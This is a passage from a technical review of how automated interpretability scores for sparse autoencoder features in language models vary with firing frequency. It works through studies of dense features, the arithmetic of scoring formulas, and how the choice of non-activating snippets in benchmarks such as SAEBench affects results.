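They were also unsure whether the penalty is an improvement. They had not tested the dictionaries on practical tasks, such as steering a model's behaviour, and they worried that the penalty might just split one uninterpretable dense feature into several rarer, equally uninterpretable ones, which they called "sweeping the problem under the rug". Gated dictionaries, which have fewer dense features to begin with, might be doing the same.

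The weighted average gives some protection against this. If a dense feature that fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.2 splits into fifty features that take turns firing and also score 0.2, the weighted average does not change, because the fifty features have the same total weight as the original. It rises only if they score better than the original. The higher weighted averages are therefore some evidence that the penalty did more than split dense features into pieces with equally low scores. But a piece of a dense feature may be easier to describe than the whole without being anything the model uses, and then a better score would not mean a better dictionary. The uniform average gives no useful protection, because fifty features in 131,000 hardly affect it.

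A commenter on the update objected that dense features might be the axes of a space the model really uses, in which several directions are active on almost every token. These features would then look meaningless individually, and splitting them would move the dictionary further from the model's own features even as its explanation scores improved. An author replied that something like this was plausible, and that the team was sharing the method as an idea to build on, not claiming it was superior. The author defended the improvised penalty by saying that machine learning often progresses this way, provided the evaluation measures the right thing. The commenter doubted that explanation scores measure the right thing.

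### Meaningful features can score badly

Later experiments supported the objection. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense features are an accident of training. They took a dictionary trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, erased the subspace spanned by its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, the new dictionary should have had about as many as the original, but it had almost none. As a control, they erased the directions of an equal number of non-dense features, and a dictionary trained on those activations still had many dense ones. The result held at widths of 16,384 and 32,768, and longer training did not reduce the number of dense features.

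Sun and colleagues also found that most dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Because a feature's value cannot be negative, a dictionary needs two features to represent a quantity that varies in both directions. An explainer given only one of them must describe half of a scale, which may be part of why dense features are hard to explain.

They then sorted dense features into types, most of which would do badly in the usual scoring pipelines for reasons that have little to do with lacking a function:

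- Position features track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text. A 32-token snippet often does not include that starting point, so neither the explainer nor the scorer can see what matters.
- Context-binding features seem to stand for whichever topic is active in the current text, so their meaning changes from one document to the next. Sun and colleagues tested this by pushing the model's activations towards one feature or its opposite and asking a language model which of the two the resulting text resembled. For the eleven best pairs, the judge could not tell in 2% to 5% of cases when its examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Explanation pipelines pool examples from many documents, so one description would have to cover all of those meanings.
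- Alphabet features raise or lower the probability that the next token starts with a certain letter. At layer 25 they make up 20% of dense features. What they have in common lies in the model's output and is hard to see in the text where they fire.
- Another group, which Sun and colleagues call nullspace features, accounts for 40% of the dense features at that layer. These features have little direct effect on which token the model predicts, and some of them adjust how confident the prediction is. They are hard to interpret from the tokens on which they fire.

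Paulo and colleagues found the same difficulty in features that are not necessarily dense. One of their features makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern, and its detection score is 0.6. Across the features they tested, those with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier to explain by their effects on the model's output.

A few dense features have a short description based on the text alone. In the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found dense features that fire mostly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Predicting whether such a feature fires from a token's part of speech alone gave an area under the ROC curve of about 0.8 for many of them. With a yes-or-no predictor, that area equals balanced accuracy, which many fuzzing and detection scores also use, although here it covers every token in the text and no language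 model acts as scorer. A feature can fire on a large share of tokens and still be about as predictable from a simple description as a typical rarer feature.

Sun and colleagues conclude that their results challenge attempts to remove dense features with improvised penalties. But they explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of rarer features. A penalty based on frequency alone cannot remove these mixtures and keep the other dense features.

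The 2025 workshop abstract *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* helps explain how dense features can be meaningful directions and still score poorly. It reports that dictionaries trained from different random starting points agree on the space that the dense features span but not on the individual features. The model may well use that space, even though each dictionary's choice of axes within it is partly arbitrary. A description of one arbitrary axis would score badly even if a good description of the whole space exists.

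None of this contradicts the trend that Smith and colleagues measured, because a feature can have a clear function and still be hard to predict from one short description. Sun and colleagues also studied only features with firing frequencies above 10%, so their findings cannot explain why scores fall as frequency rises among the thousands of less common features.

### Large studies without a frequency breakdown

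Other reports on dictionaries for language models often repeat that dense features are hard to interpret, but few measure how scores vary with frequency. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write that features firing on more than 10% of tokens tend to be less interpretable, but that their interpretability improves as dictionaries become sparser. They measured firing frequencies over about 10 million tokens and, in a separate automated study, had Google's Gemini Flash explain and simulate 1,000 features from each of 154 dictionaries. These measurements could be combined to plot score against frequency for roughly 154,000 features, but the paper compares scores only by dictionary design, layer and position in the model.

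That comparison provides little evidence about dense features. At most 0.06% of a dictionary's features are dense, so a random sample of 1,000 contains fewer than one on average. JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries have more dense features than Gated ones, yet all three designs got similar average scores. An average that weights every feature equally would be similar whether the dense features were clear or meaningless. Gemini Flash also simulated each feature on the same sequences it had used to write the explanation, though without seeing the true values, so a description that fits only those sequences would still score well. The human part of the study was much smaller, with five raters judging 405 features in all.

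*Gemma Scope* (2024), the technical report for the public Gemma dictionaries, repeats the results of that study and finds little difference between designs. It also includes histograms of firing frequency, but reports them separately from the interpretability scores.

He and colleagues had GPT-4o rate 768 features of Llama 3.1 8B from 1 to 5 for how consistent their strongest examples were. From a manual check, they estimated that about 10% of the features were uninterpretable. They did not break the ratings down by frequency. However, they assumed that features that fire too often are likely to be uninterpretable, so they aimed to keep features that fire on more than 10% of tokens below 2% of the dictionary. The ratings would not have tested this assumption well, because they used only the 20 strongest examples of each feature. A feature that fires on a tenth of all tokens may have a clear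 pattern in those examples and none in the rest.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* reports a similar pattern in a protein model, where almost none of the features in a high-frequency band had a clear meaning.

### Wider dictionaries have rarer features and higher scores

Comparing dictionaries of different widths indirectly tests how scores vary with firing frequency. He et al. kept 50 features active per token at both widths, and the whole distribution of firing frequencies shifted downwards in the wider dictionaries. If rarer features score higher, wider dictionaries should score higher too.

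Paulo and colleagues found that scores change with firing frequency. The table gives the median score for each set of features, with the interquartile range in brackets. The neurons are the language model's own, and Paulo and colleagues counted a neuron as firing only when it was among the 32 or 256 most active on a token.

| What they scored | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 features | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
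| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 features | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 features | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) |

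The larger Gemma dictionary is eight times as wide as the smaller one, and its scores are 0.03 higher for fuzzing and 0.04 higher for detection. These differences are small compared with the spread within each dictionary, where the middle half of the scores covers about 0.2.

The direction agrees with the DeepMind trend, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of frequency, because a wider dictionary contains different features, many of them narrower, rather than the same features firing less often. For example, He and colleagues found a Brexit feature in a wide dictionary, and its closest match in the narrower ones was a general feature for historical movements. The Brexit feature may be easier to describe because it is specific, and its rarity may be only a side effect. The scored samples also differ, since the minimum number of firings excludes more of the wide dictionary than of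 the narrow one.

The Gemma dictionaries may also differ in which part of the model they were trained on. Paulo and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, score higher than those trained on the output of a single component called the MLP. They do not specify in their table which of the two the Gemma dictionaries used, so this difference could account for part of the gap. The Llama dictionary is wider still and scores higher, but it was trained on a different model, using the same text collection that Paulo and colleagues used for scoring.

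The neurons come closer to a controlled comparison, because the same units appear at two firing frequencies. Counting only the top 32 neurons per token as firing, instead of the top 256, makes the average neuron fire an eighth as often. For Gemma, this raised fuzzing scores by 0.03 and detection scores by 0.02. For Llama, fuzzing rose by 0.01 and detection did not change. The stricter rule also discards each neuron's weaker firings, which are usually harder to explain, so activation strength changes along with frequency.

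## Do the score formulas themselves depend on firing frequency?

Two features with equally good descriptions can get different scores because one fires more often than the other. Whether this happens depends on the scoring formula and on the mix of text the scorer reads. Some combinations lower the scores of rare features, some raise them, and some have no effect.

### The arithmetic with quality held fixed

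Suppose a scorer judges a set of items, which may be tokens or snippets, and the feature fires on a share p of them. Working from the description, the scorer correctly flags a share t of the items on which the feature fires and wrongly flags a share f of the rest. Every item then belongs to one of four groups:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | pt | p(1 − t) | p |
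| Feature does not fire | (1 − p)f | (1 − p)(1 − f) | 1 − p |
| Total | q = pt + (1 − p)f | 1 − q | 1 |

Suppose a feature fires on a share p of the items, and the scorer flags a share q of them, with true positive rate t and false positive rate f. Balanced accuracy is (t + 1 − f)/2, which does not depend on p. Precision, the share of flagged items on which the feature fires, is pt/q, so it does depend on p.

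The correlation takes one more step. The covariance of two yes-or-no quantities is the share of items where both are yes minus the product of their separate shares, here pt − pq. Since t − q = (1 − p)(t − f), the covariance is p(1 − p)(t − f). Dividing by the two standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)), gives

r = (t − f) · √( p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q)) )

A fairly good description might have t = 0.8 and f = 0.05. The table also includes plain accuracy (the share of all answers that are right) and the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and t).

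| p | Balanced accuracy | Plain accuracy | Precision | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.875 | 0.935 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 0.01 | 0.875 | 0.949 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.875 | 0.950 | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.11 |
| 0.0001 | 0.875 | 0.950 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 | 0.03 |

The scorer has the same hit rate and false positive rate in every row. In a million tokens with p = 0.1, it finds 80,000 true firings and adds 45,000 false ones. With p = 0.0001, it finds 80 true firings and adds about 50,000 false ones, so almost all the tokens it flags are false positives. Once the firing frequency p is well below the false positive rate f, precision falls in proportion to p and correlation in proportion to its square root, so a feature 100 times rarer has a correlation about 10 times lower.

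Plain accuracy is nearly uninformative at the bottom of the table. A scorer that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

### The evaluator chooses p

The p in these formulas is the share of *scored* items on which the feature fires. It equals the firing frequency only if the scored tokens are a random sample of text, which most pipelines do not use. Paulo and colleagues score every feature on an even split of activating and non-activating snippets, so p is 0.5 whether a feature fires on 1 token in 20 or 1 in 50,000. If t and f are also fixed, none of the formulas gives a score that varies with firing frequency.

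The earlier EleutherAI pipeline used 50 activating and 20 non-activating examples, so p was about 0.71, and it reported balanced accuracy to allow for the imbalance. The description above would have a plain accuracy of 0.84 on that mix and 0.875 on an even one. The mix is the same for every feature, so it matters when comparing papers but not when comparing features within one paper.

The share p can also vary with frequency inside a single pipeline. In Karvonen and colleagues' benchmark, ten of the 14 test sequences are random. A rare feature will almost never fire in those ten, so p is 4/14, and the description above gets a plain accuracy of 0.91. A dense feature may fire somewhere in all 14, so p is 1 and the accuracy is t, or 0.80. An equally good description therefore scores about 0.11 lower for the densest features than for the rarest. If t were higher than 1 − f, accuracy would rise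 with frequency instead. I calculated this effect from the benchmark's design and it is not a measured result, but it is a reason to distrust frequency trends in plain accuracy.

### Simulation on selected text and on random text

Simulation scores are correlations, so they depend heavily on the choice of text. They use the strength of each firing as well as its presence, but the yes-or-no formula is still a fair guide to them. Paulo and colleagues point out that a predictor could capture most of a sparse feature's variance by giving the feature's average non-zero value where it should fire and zero elsewhere.

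According to Atkinson and Feucht's class notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Bills and colleagues had trouble scoring explanations on random text because neurons tend to fire rarely, which makes it hard to get a representative sample of activations. They therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which test the simulator on a mixture of the strongest examples and random ones. OpenAI's announcement counted over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons with explanations scoring at least 0.8, and took this score to mean that the explanations account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Accounting for that behavior is a narrower achievement than predicting the neuron's activations on ordinary text.

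Samples are small because scoring each feature takes many tokens. Paulo and colleagues estimate that simulating one feature on 100 snippets takes about 105,000 input tokens, against 17,000 for detection. They describe oversampling strong examples as a way to reduce variance with little compute, though it introduces bias.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, compared the two kinds of sample on early dictionaries. They took one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and gave GPT-4 five of a feature's 20 strongest fragments to explain. GPT-3.5 then simulated the feature on five other strong fragments and five random ones, 640 tokens in all. They skipped any feature whose activation varied in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. The random fragments also had to show some variation in the feature's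 activation. Without that rule, a feature firing on 1 token in 10,000 would have about a 94% chance of not firing in 640 random tokens, which would leave the correlation undefined.

The correlation for a sparse feature can depend heavily on which fragments are sampled. Suppose a feature fires on 8 of the 64 tokens in each strong fragment and on 1 token in each random fragment. In the mixed sample, p is 0.07, and with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05 the correlation is 0.63. If all ten fragments are random, p is 1/64 and the correlation falls to 0.39. A unit that fires on half of all tokens has a correlation of 0.76 in both samples.

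Cunningham and colleagues found that random-only scores were much lower than top-and-random ones. Their features still beat the alternatives, including single neurons and random directions, especially in the early layers. They noted that random-only scoring probably understates this advantage, because their features are sparser than the baselines and so fire less in a given fragment. The arithmetic supports this, because they set the negative values of random directions to zero. If a direction's values are centred on zero, it then fires on about half of all tokens, like the 0.76 unit.

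They gave another reason to expect low random-only scores, which is that the features have heavy-tailed activations, so a few very large values matter a lot and a small random sample usually misses them. Enough text would remove this shortfall but not the loss from false flags. A scorer with f = 0.05 gets a correlation of about 0.03 for a 1-in-10,000 feature however many random tokens it reads. A low random-only score for a rare feature can therefore mean either that the sample was too small or that the description predicts badly on ordinary text.

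The same paper reports weak correlations that hint at a frequency trend under top-and-random scoring. Across dictionaries of several widths, scores had a correlation of about 0.2 with the skew of a feature's activations and −0.09 with their mean. A feature that is usually zero and occasionally large has a high skew and a low mean, so rarer features may have scored slightly better. But skew also depends on how activation strengths are distributed.

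### Testing the formulas with labels that are too narrow or too broad

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests whether each of 18 formulas, including those used in 19 earlier studies, gives a wrong description a lower score than a right one. It represents every evaluation as two lists with one entry per input. One list records how strongly the unit fires, and the other records whether the concept in the description is present.

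Their motivating example has six pictures, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron that fires on the three pets. The description "animal" has perfect recall (the quantity t above) although it is too broad, and "dog" has perfect precision although it is too narrow. Intersection over union divides the number of inputs that both fire and match the description by the number that do either. Only the correct description, "pet", scores 1, while "dog" scores 0.67 and "animal" scores 0.5.

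Two tests generalise this example:

- The missing-labels test deletes each of the correct concept labels with probability one half, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
- The extra-labels test adds labels to randomly chosen inputs until there are about twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

A reliable formula should give a lower score after either change. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every score to between 0 and 1 and counted a drop only if it exceeded 0.001. A formula passed if the score dropped for more than 90% of units. The units came from eight settings, six in vision models and two in language models (GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL). They also simulated ideal units that fire exactly when the concept is present, at five firing frequencies from 0.499 to 0.0001.

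The table gives the share of real units whose score dropped, averaged over the eight settings.

| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails extra labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | Fails extra labels |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | Fails extra labels |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails extra labels |
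| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails missing labels |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2% | 99.5% | Fails missing labels |
| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails missing labels |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails missing labels |
| Plain accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails both |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | Fails both |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
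| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Passes |

The "inverse" formulas swap the roles of prediction and truth, treating the unit as a detector for the concept. Mean activation difference compares a unit's average activation on inputs with and without the concept. Two other formulas gave borderline results.

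### The failures come from rare concepts

Most of the failing formulas work well when the concept is common, and their problems start when it appears in less than a tenth of inputs. On ideal units that fire at least that often, every formula except recall could pick out an over-broad description in the extra-labels test, though the top-and-random versions were already less reliable.

In the extra-labels test on an ideal unit, the true positive rate t is 1 and the number of false flags equals the number of true firings. Precision is therefore 0.5, and the false positive rate f is p/(1 − p), which shrinks as the firing frequency p does. Balanced accuracy falls from 1 to 1 − p/(2(1 − p)), a drop of 0.056 at p = 0.1, 0.005 at 0.01 and 0.00005 at 0.0001. A description that covers twice as much text as it should therefore gets a balanced accuracy of almost exactly 1 if the feature is rare. F1 drops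 by a third at every frequency, and the correlation drops from 1 to between 0.67 and 0.71 for any p of 0.1 or less.

Top-and-random correlation fails for a related reason. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the 0.2% on which the unit fires most strongly and 25 at random. An extra label can affect the score only if it falls on one of the random inputs, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. That is 93% at p = 0.1, 22% at 0.01 and 2.5% at 0.001, close to their simulated detection rates of 92.8%, 22.6% and 2.7%. Correlation on uniformly sampled inputs passes both tests, so the sampling causes the failure.

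This sampling pushes the correlation towards a measure of recall. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found so many errors in explanations that Bills and colleagues' method scored highly.

Real units followed the same pattern. With balanced accuracy, the extra labels lowered the score for every unit in the two settings based on bird attributes, where each attribute appears in at least 5% of pictures. They lowered it for 24% of the final-layer units of an image classifier whose basic classes each cover 0.1% of pictures, and for under 10% of the GPT-2 units that predict the 500 most common tokens. Most sparse autoencoder features are rarer than a common token.

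These percentages depend partly on the cutoff of 0.001. When Oikarinen and colleagues lowered it to 0.0001, the share for the image classifier rose from 23% to 99.8%, because the score had nearly always dropped, but by very little. Such small drops are useless in practice because sampling error hides them. With 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets, and t and f as in the first example, the standard error of balanced accuracy is about 0.02, roughly four times the drop at p = 0.01.

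Random extra labels may also make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. In a variant of the test on the image classifier, Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the random labels with the smallest real category containing the correct one. They call the results essentially identical, and balanced accuracy still fails, but the share of units whose score dropped rose from 0% to 65%. Real categories are probably often more than twice as large as the classes inside them, which makes the error easier to detect.

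In a separate experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units with a known function, such as a classifier's output for one category. They scored every pairing of unit and description and measured how reliably the correct pairings ranked highest, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, and balanced accuracy scored 0.80. Top-and-random correlation scored 0.66, and Spearman correlation 0.09. They caution that output units may differ systematically from units inside a network.

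### What "equally good" means for a rare feature

Balanced accuracy fails the extra-labels test even though it did not change with p in the first table, while correlation passes the test despite falling sharply in the table. The results differ because the table and the test hold different quantities fixed.

The first table fixes the false-flag rate at 5%, so for a 1-in-10,000 feature the description flags over 600 tokens for every true firing it finds. The extra-labels test fixes precision at 0.5, so the description flags one false token for every true one at any frequency. For rare features, the correlation on random text is close to √(t × precision), so it barely changes with frequency when precision is fixed.

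Either assumption may be the better one for a particular feature. A narrow description such as "the word *knots* as a unit of speed" leaves a competent scorer little room for error, so f should fall as the feature gets rarer. But scorers also make mistakes that have little to do with the description, and these keep f from falling below some minimum. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, a follow-up on vision models, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured an error rate of about 13% among paid online raters. If one such rater labelled a concept present in 1 picture in 1,000, a perfect description would get a correlation of about 0.07.

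They showed raters more of the inputs that matter most for the correlation, then corrected for the oversampling. An image-text model first guessed which pictures contained the concept, and pictures that seemed to contain it and strongly activated the unit got a higher chance of selection. Each selected picture was then weighted by its chance under uniform sampling divided by its actual chance, which removes the bias that ordinary top-and-random scoring leaves in. The method needed about 30 times fewer ratings than uniform sampling for the same error. A better way of combining several raters' answers reduced the ratings needed by roughly another factor of five, and the estimated cost of the study fell from $108,000 to $720.

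The correction cannot make up for a sample with too few informative negatives. Suppose a feature fires in 1 snippet in 10,000, and the scorer correctly flags 80 of 100 activating snippets. If it also flags none of 100 random non-activating snippets, its estimated precision on ordinary text is 1, but a single false flag would lower the estimate to 0.008. A description with a true precision of 0.5 would produce one false flag in about 12,500 such snippets. Harder non-activating text would reveal errors with fewer snippets, but the score would then also depend on how that text was chosen.

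### Which trends a formula can produce

The table shows what happens to the scores as features get rarer if the recall t stays the same.

| Score and scored text | If the false-flag rate stays the same | If precision on ordinary text stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy or AUC, any mix | No trend | Rarer features score higher |
| Precision, F1 or correlation, random text | Rarer features score lower | Little or no trend |
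| Precision, F1 or correlation, fixed share of activating items | No trend | Rarer features score higher |

The same descriptions can produce opposite trends under different scores. Suppose a feature that fires on 1 item in 100 has a false positive rate f of 0.05, one that fires on 1 in 10,000 has f = 0.005, and both have a true positive rate t of 0.8. From the more common feature to the rarer one, balanced accuracy rises from 0.875 to 0.90, while correlation on random text falls from 0.32 to 0.11. A paper using balanced accuracy would therefore report that rare features are easier to explain, and a paper using correlation would report the opposite.

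Smith and colleagues found that scores fall as frequency rises, which matches the direction of the right-hand column. The collapse of correlation on random text doesn't explain this, because their scorer read a chosen mix of sequences, and the collapse would have pushed the scores the other way. Over-broad descriptions could account for part of the trend. If every description covered twice as many snippets as it should, balanced accuracy on an even mix would be 0.94 for a feature that fires in 10% of snippets and 0.995 for one that fires in 1%. If every description covered five times as many, the figures would be 0.78 and 0.98. Even then, rarer features could score at most 0.02 higher, so the formulas can produce a clear decline among features that fire in more than about 1% of snippets but hardly any difference among the rest.

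## Does the choice of non-activating text make rare features look easier?

Choosing non-activating text at random probably makes rare features look easier, but nobody has measured by how much. The false-flag rate f depends on how closely the non-activating snippets resemble the text on which a feature fires. Most pipelines pick those snippets at random, and a random snippet almost never resembles the text that activates a rare feature. A dense feature fires in most random snippets, so the ones left as non-activating examples are unusual text.

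### Random snippets hide over-broad descriptions

Suppose the *knots* feature fires in 1 snippet in 20,000, and the description "text about ships and sailing" fits 1 in 500, or 40 times as many. If the scorer reads 100 random non-activating snippets, there is an 82% chance that none is about ships or sailing. On average, the description's extra breadth lowers balanced accuracy by 0.001. The description "the word *knots*" is also too broad, because it covers knots in rope and hair. If those uses appear in 1 snippet in 10,000, only about 1 test in 100 will include one.

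In an appendix on adversarial examples, Paulo and colleagues argue that because most features fire on less than 0.1% of the text, random non-activating snippets are very diverse and unlikely to contain the token on which a given feature fires. A test using such snippets cannot distinguish a feature that fires on that token everywhere from one that fires on it only in a particular context. The problem should get worse as dictionaries grow and their features become rarer and more specific.

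Over-broad descriptions are easier to detect for common features than for rare ones, because the extra text they fit makes up a noticeable share of any random sample.

A wrong description still scores poorly when the non-activating snippets are easy to reject. When Paulo and colleagues gave the scorer random descriptions, the median detection score was 0.51, because a scorer with an irrelevant description rejects the activating snippets along with the others. Random snippets also penalize some broad descriptions. Descriptions written from a feature's strongest examples helped the scorer reject non-activating snippets better than those written from its whole range, so the broader descriptions must have led it to flag some of these snippets incorrectly. But random snippets are a poor test of whether a description on the right subject is specific enough.

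### When a feature is rarely silent

If a feature fires on a share p of tokens and its firings are independent, the chance that a snippet of L tokens contains at least one firing is

1 − (1 − p)^L

The table applies this to 32-token snippets and to a sample of 10 million tokens, which contains 312,500 of them.

| Firing frequency | Snippets with at least one firing | Silent snippets in 10 million tokens |
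|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 311,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 302,700 |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 226,600 |
| 1 in 10 | 97% | 10,700 |
| 1 in 5 | 99.9% | 250 |
| 3 in 10 | 99.999% | 3 |

Almost any snippet can serve as a non-activating example for a rare feature. For a feature that fires on a tenth of tokens, only 1 in 29 snippets of 32 tokens can. If that feature responds to common verbs, a snippet without one is likely to be a price list, a bibliography or a table of numbers. A test with equal numbers of activating and non-activating snippets takes half its items from this 3% of the text.

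The effect on the score depends on how closely the non-activating text resembles the activating text. If the two look different, a scorer can easily tell them apart, and even a vague description such as "ordinary English prose" will score well. If they look alike, as they would for a feature that fires on most but not all uses of "is", the scorer will accept nearly everything and score about 0.5. On random snippets, the same description would be right about 97% of the time. Paulo and colleagues' feature for linking verbs shows how hard it can be to tell similar snippets apart. The scorer rejected a snippet in which the feature fired on the "is" of "this is technically correct syntax", and accepted a non-activating one that also contained "is".

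A feature with independent firings and a frequency above about 22% would have fewer than 100 silent snippets in 10 million tokens. A pipeline that requires 100 would therefore leave out the most common features as well as the rarest.

In real text, a feature's firings cluster, so snippets in which it never fires are more common than they would be if its firings were spread evenly. Suppose a tenth of a collection is source code, and a feature fires on every token of code but never on ordinary prose. The feature is dense, but its non-activating snippets are as easy as those of a rare feature. The share of snippets in which a feature fires is therefore a better guide than its per-token frequency to how hard its random non-activating snippets are.

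### The 14 snippets in SAEBench

In the test by Karvonen and colleagues, the feature fires in four of the fourteen snippets by design. The other ten are random, so it may fire in some of those too. A very rare feature will nearly always be inactive in all ten, so a scorer that always answers no has an accuracy of 10/14, or 0.71, without using the description.

The labelling rule matters for dense features. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, a study that ran the benchmark on 90 dictionaries, describe it in detail. Each snippet is 21 tokens long. Any snippet counts as activating if the feature's highest value in it exceeds 1% of its highest value in the strongest snippets, and this includes the random ones. A random snippet that activates a dense feature therefore gets the correct label. What changes is the mix of right answers:

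| Firing frequency | Random snippets that activate, of 10 | Accuracy if always "no" | Accuracy if always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 10 | 8.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 3 in 10 | 10.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

These figures assume that firings are independent. Clustering and the 1% threshold both make random snippets more likely to contain no firings, which moves each feature towards the top of the table.

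Without any understanding of a feature, a scorer can get about 0.7 if the feature is rare and 0.5 if it fires on about 1 token in 60. The score available this way rises again for dense features, but a scorer would need to be able to tell that a feature is dense to benefit. It is given only the description, which the explainer wrote from 15 snippets chosen because the feature fires in them, so neither model has any information about how often the feature fires in ordinary text. A scorer that answers yes only for a clear match does well on rare features by default and badly on dense ones.

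Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested SAEBench on a dictionary with random weights and a threshold set so that about 125 features were active on each token, as in the trained Gemma Scope dictionary it replaced. On samples of 200 features, the random dictionary scored 0.694 and the trained one 0.790. In the even-mix detection test of Paulo and colleagues, an untrained dictionary scored 0.54 and a trained one 0.74. The two studies used different models and dictionaries, but the mix of snippets alone could explain why an untrained dictionary scores so much higher in SAEBench.

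With 125 of 16,384 features active per token, the average feature fires on about 1 token in 130. Always answering no would then score between 0.61 and 0.71, depending on how unevenly the firings are spread. The random dictionary's score is close to 0.71, which suggests that the scorer was mostly answering no, though the average alone cannot prove it. The trained dictionary's 0.790 is therefore only 0.08 to 0.18 above what a scorer could get without reading any description.

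The mix of snippets also affects comparisons between dictionary widths. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rose as they widened dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features. With 100 features active per token, the average feature fires on 1 token in 41 in the narrowest dictionary and 1 in 655 in the widest. If every feature fired at its dictionary's average rate, and every description led the scorer to accept 80% of activating snippets and 5% of the others, the wide dictionary would score 0.90 and the narrow one 0.86, even though the descriptions were equally good. Most features are rarer than the average, so the real effect is probably smaller. But the measured differences between widths are small too. Chanin measured 0.820 for a Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,000 features and 0.839 for one with 65,000.

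### Snippets chosen to be confusing

A harder test uses text that resembles the activating snippets but does not activate the feature. One way to find it is to search the text that activates other features with nearly the same decoder direction, since these features often respond to related text. For *knots*, one of them might respond to other units of speed, or to wind in weather reports.

In 2024, EleutherAI replaced the random snippets in the detection test with the strongest examples of each feature's ten nearest neighbours. Balanced accuracy fell from above 80% to about chance, then recovered as they moved to more distant neighbours. The drop overstates the errors in the descriptions, because similar features often fire on the same text and EleutherAI did not remove the snippets on which both fired. A scorer that correctly accepted such a snippet would have been marked wrong.

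EleutherAI also ran a test that needs no chosen snippets. For each of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features, they asked a model to write ten texts that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, the texts did not activate the feature. Some of these descriptions may have left out context that the feature needs, an omission that random snippets would seldom reveal, but the model may also have written poor examples.

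Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the overlap. The paper mainly studies a single direction that dominates the activations of many language models and distorts measures of dictionary quality, but it also tests feature descriptions on eight models. One language model described 100 randomly chosen active features per dictionary, and another judged from each description whether the feature fired at the end of an excerpt. The two models then swapped roles. For each feature, the excerpts included up to 50 on which it fired, 50 random ones on which it was silent, and up to 50 on which it was silent but a feature with a similar decoder direction fired. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5.

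The score averaged 0.77 against random excerpts and 0.68 against the harder ones, across the eight models and both role assignments. It fell in all 16 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.16. The score's margin over guessing shrank by more than a third, although the features and descriptions were the same.

Neither EleutherAI nor Delisle and Tan sorted these results by firing frequency, and no published study seems to have done so. Delisle and Tan did compare the random features with the 100 whose removal damages the language model most, but that measures importance, not frequency. In five of the models, with Qwen writing the descriptions, the important features scored only 0.47 to 0.57 even against random excerpts. Their descriptions were already useless, so the scores had little room to fall, and the harder excerpts lowered them by only 0.01 to 0.08. If dense features also start from low scores,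 a frequency breakdown would show a small drop for them for that reason alone.

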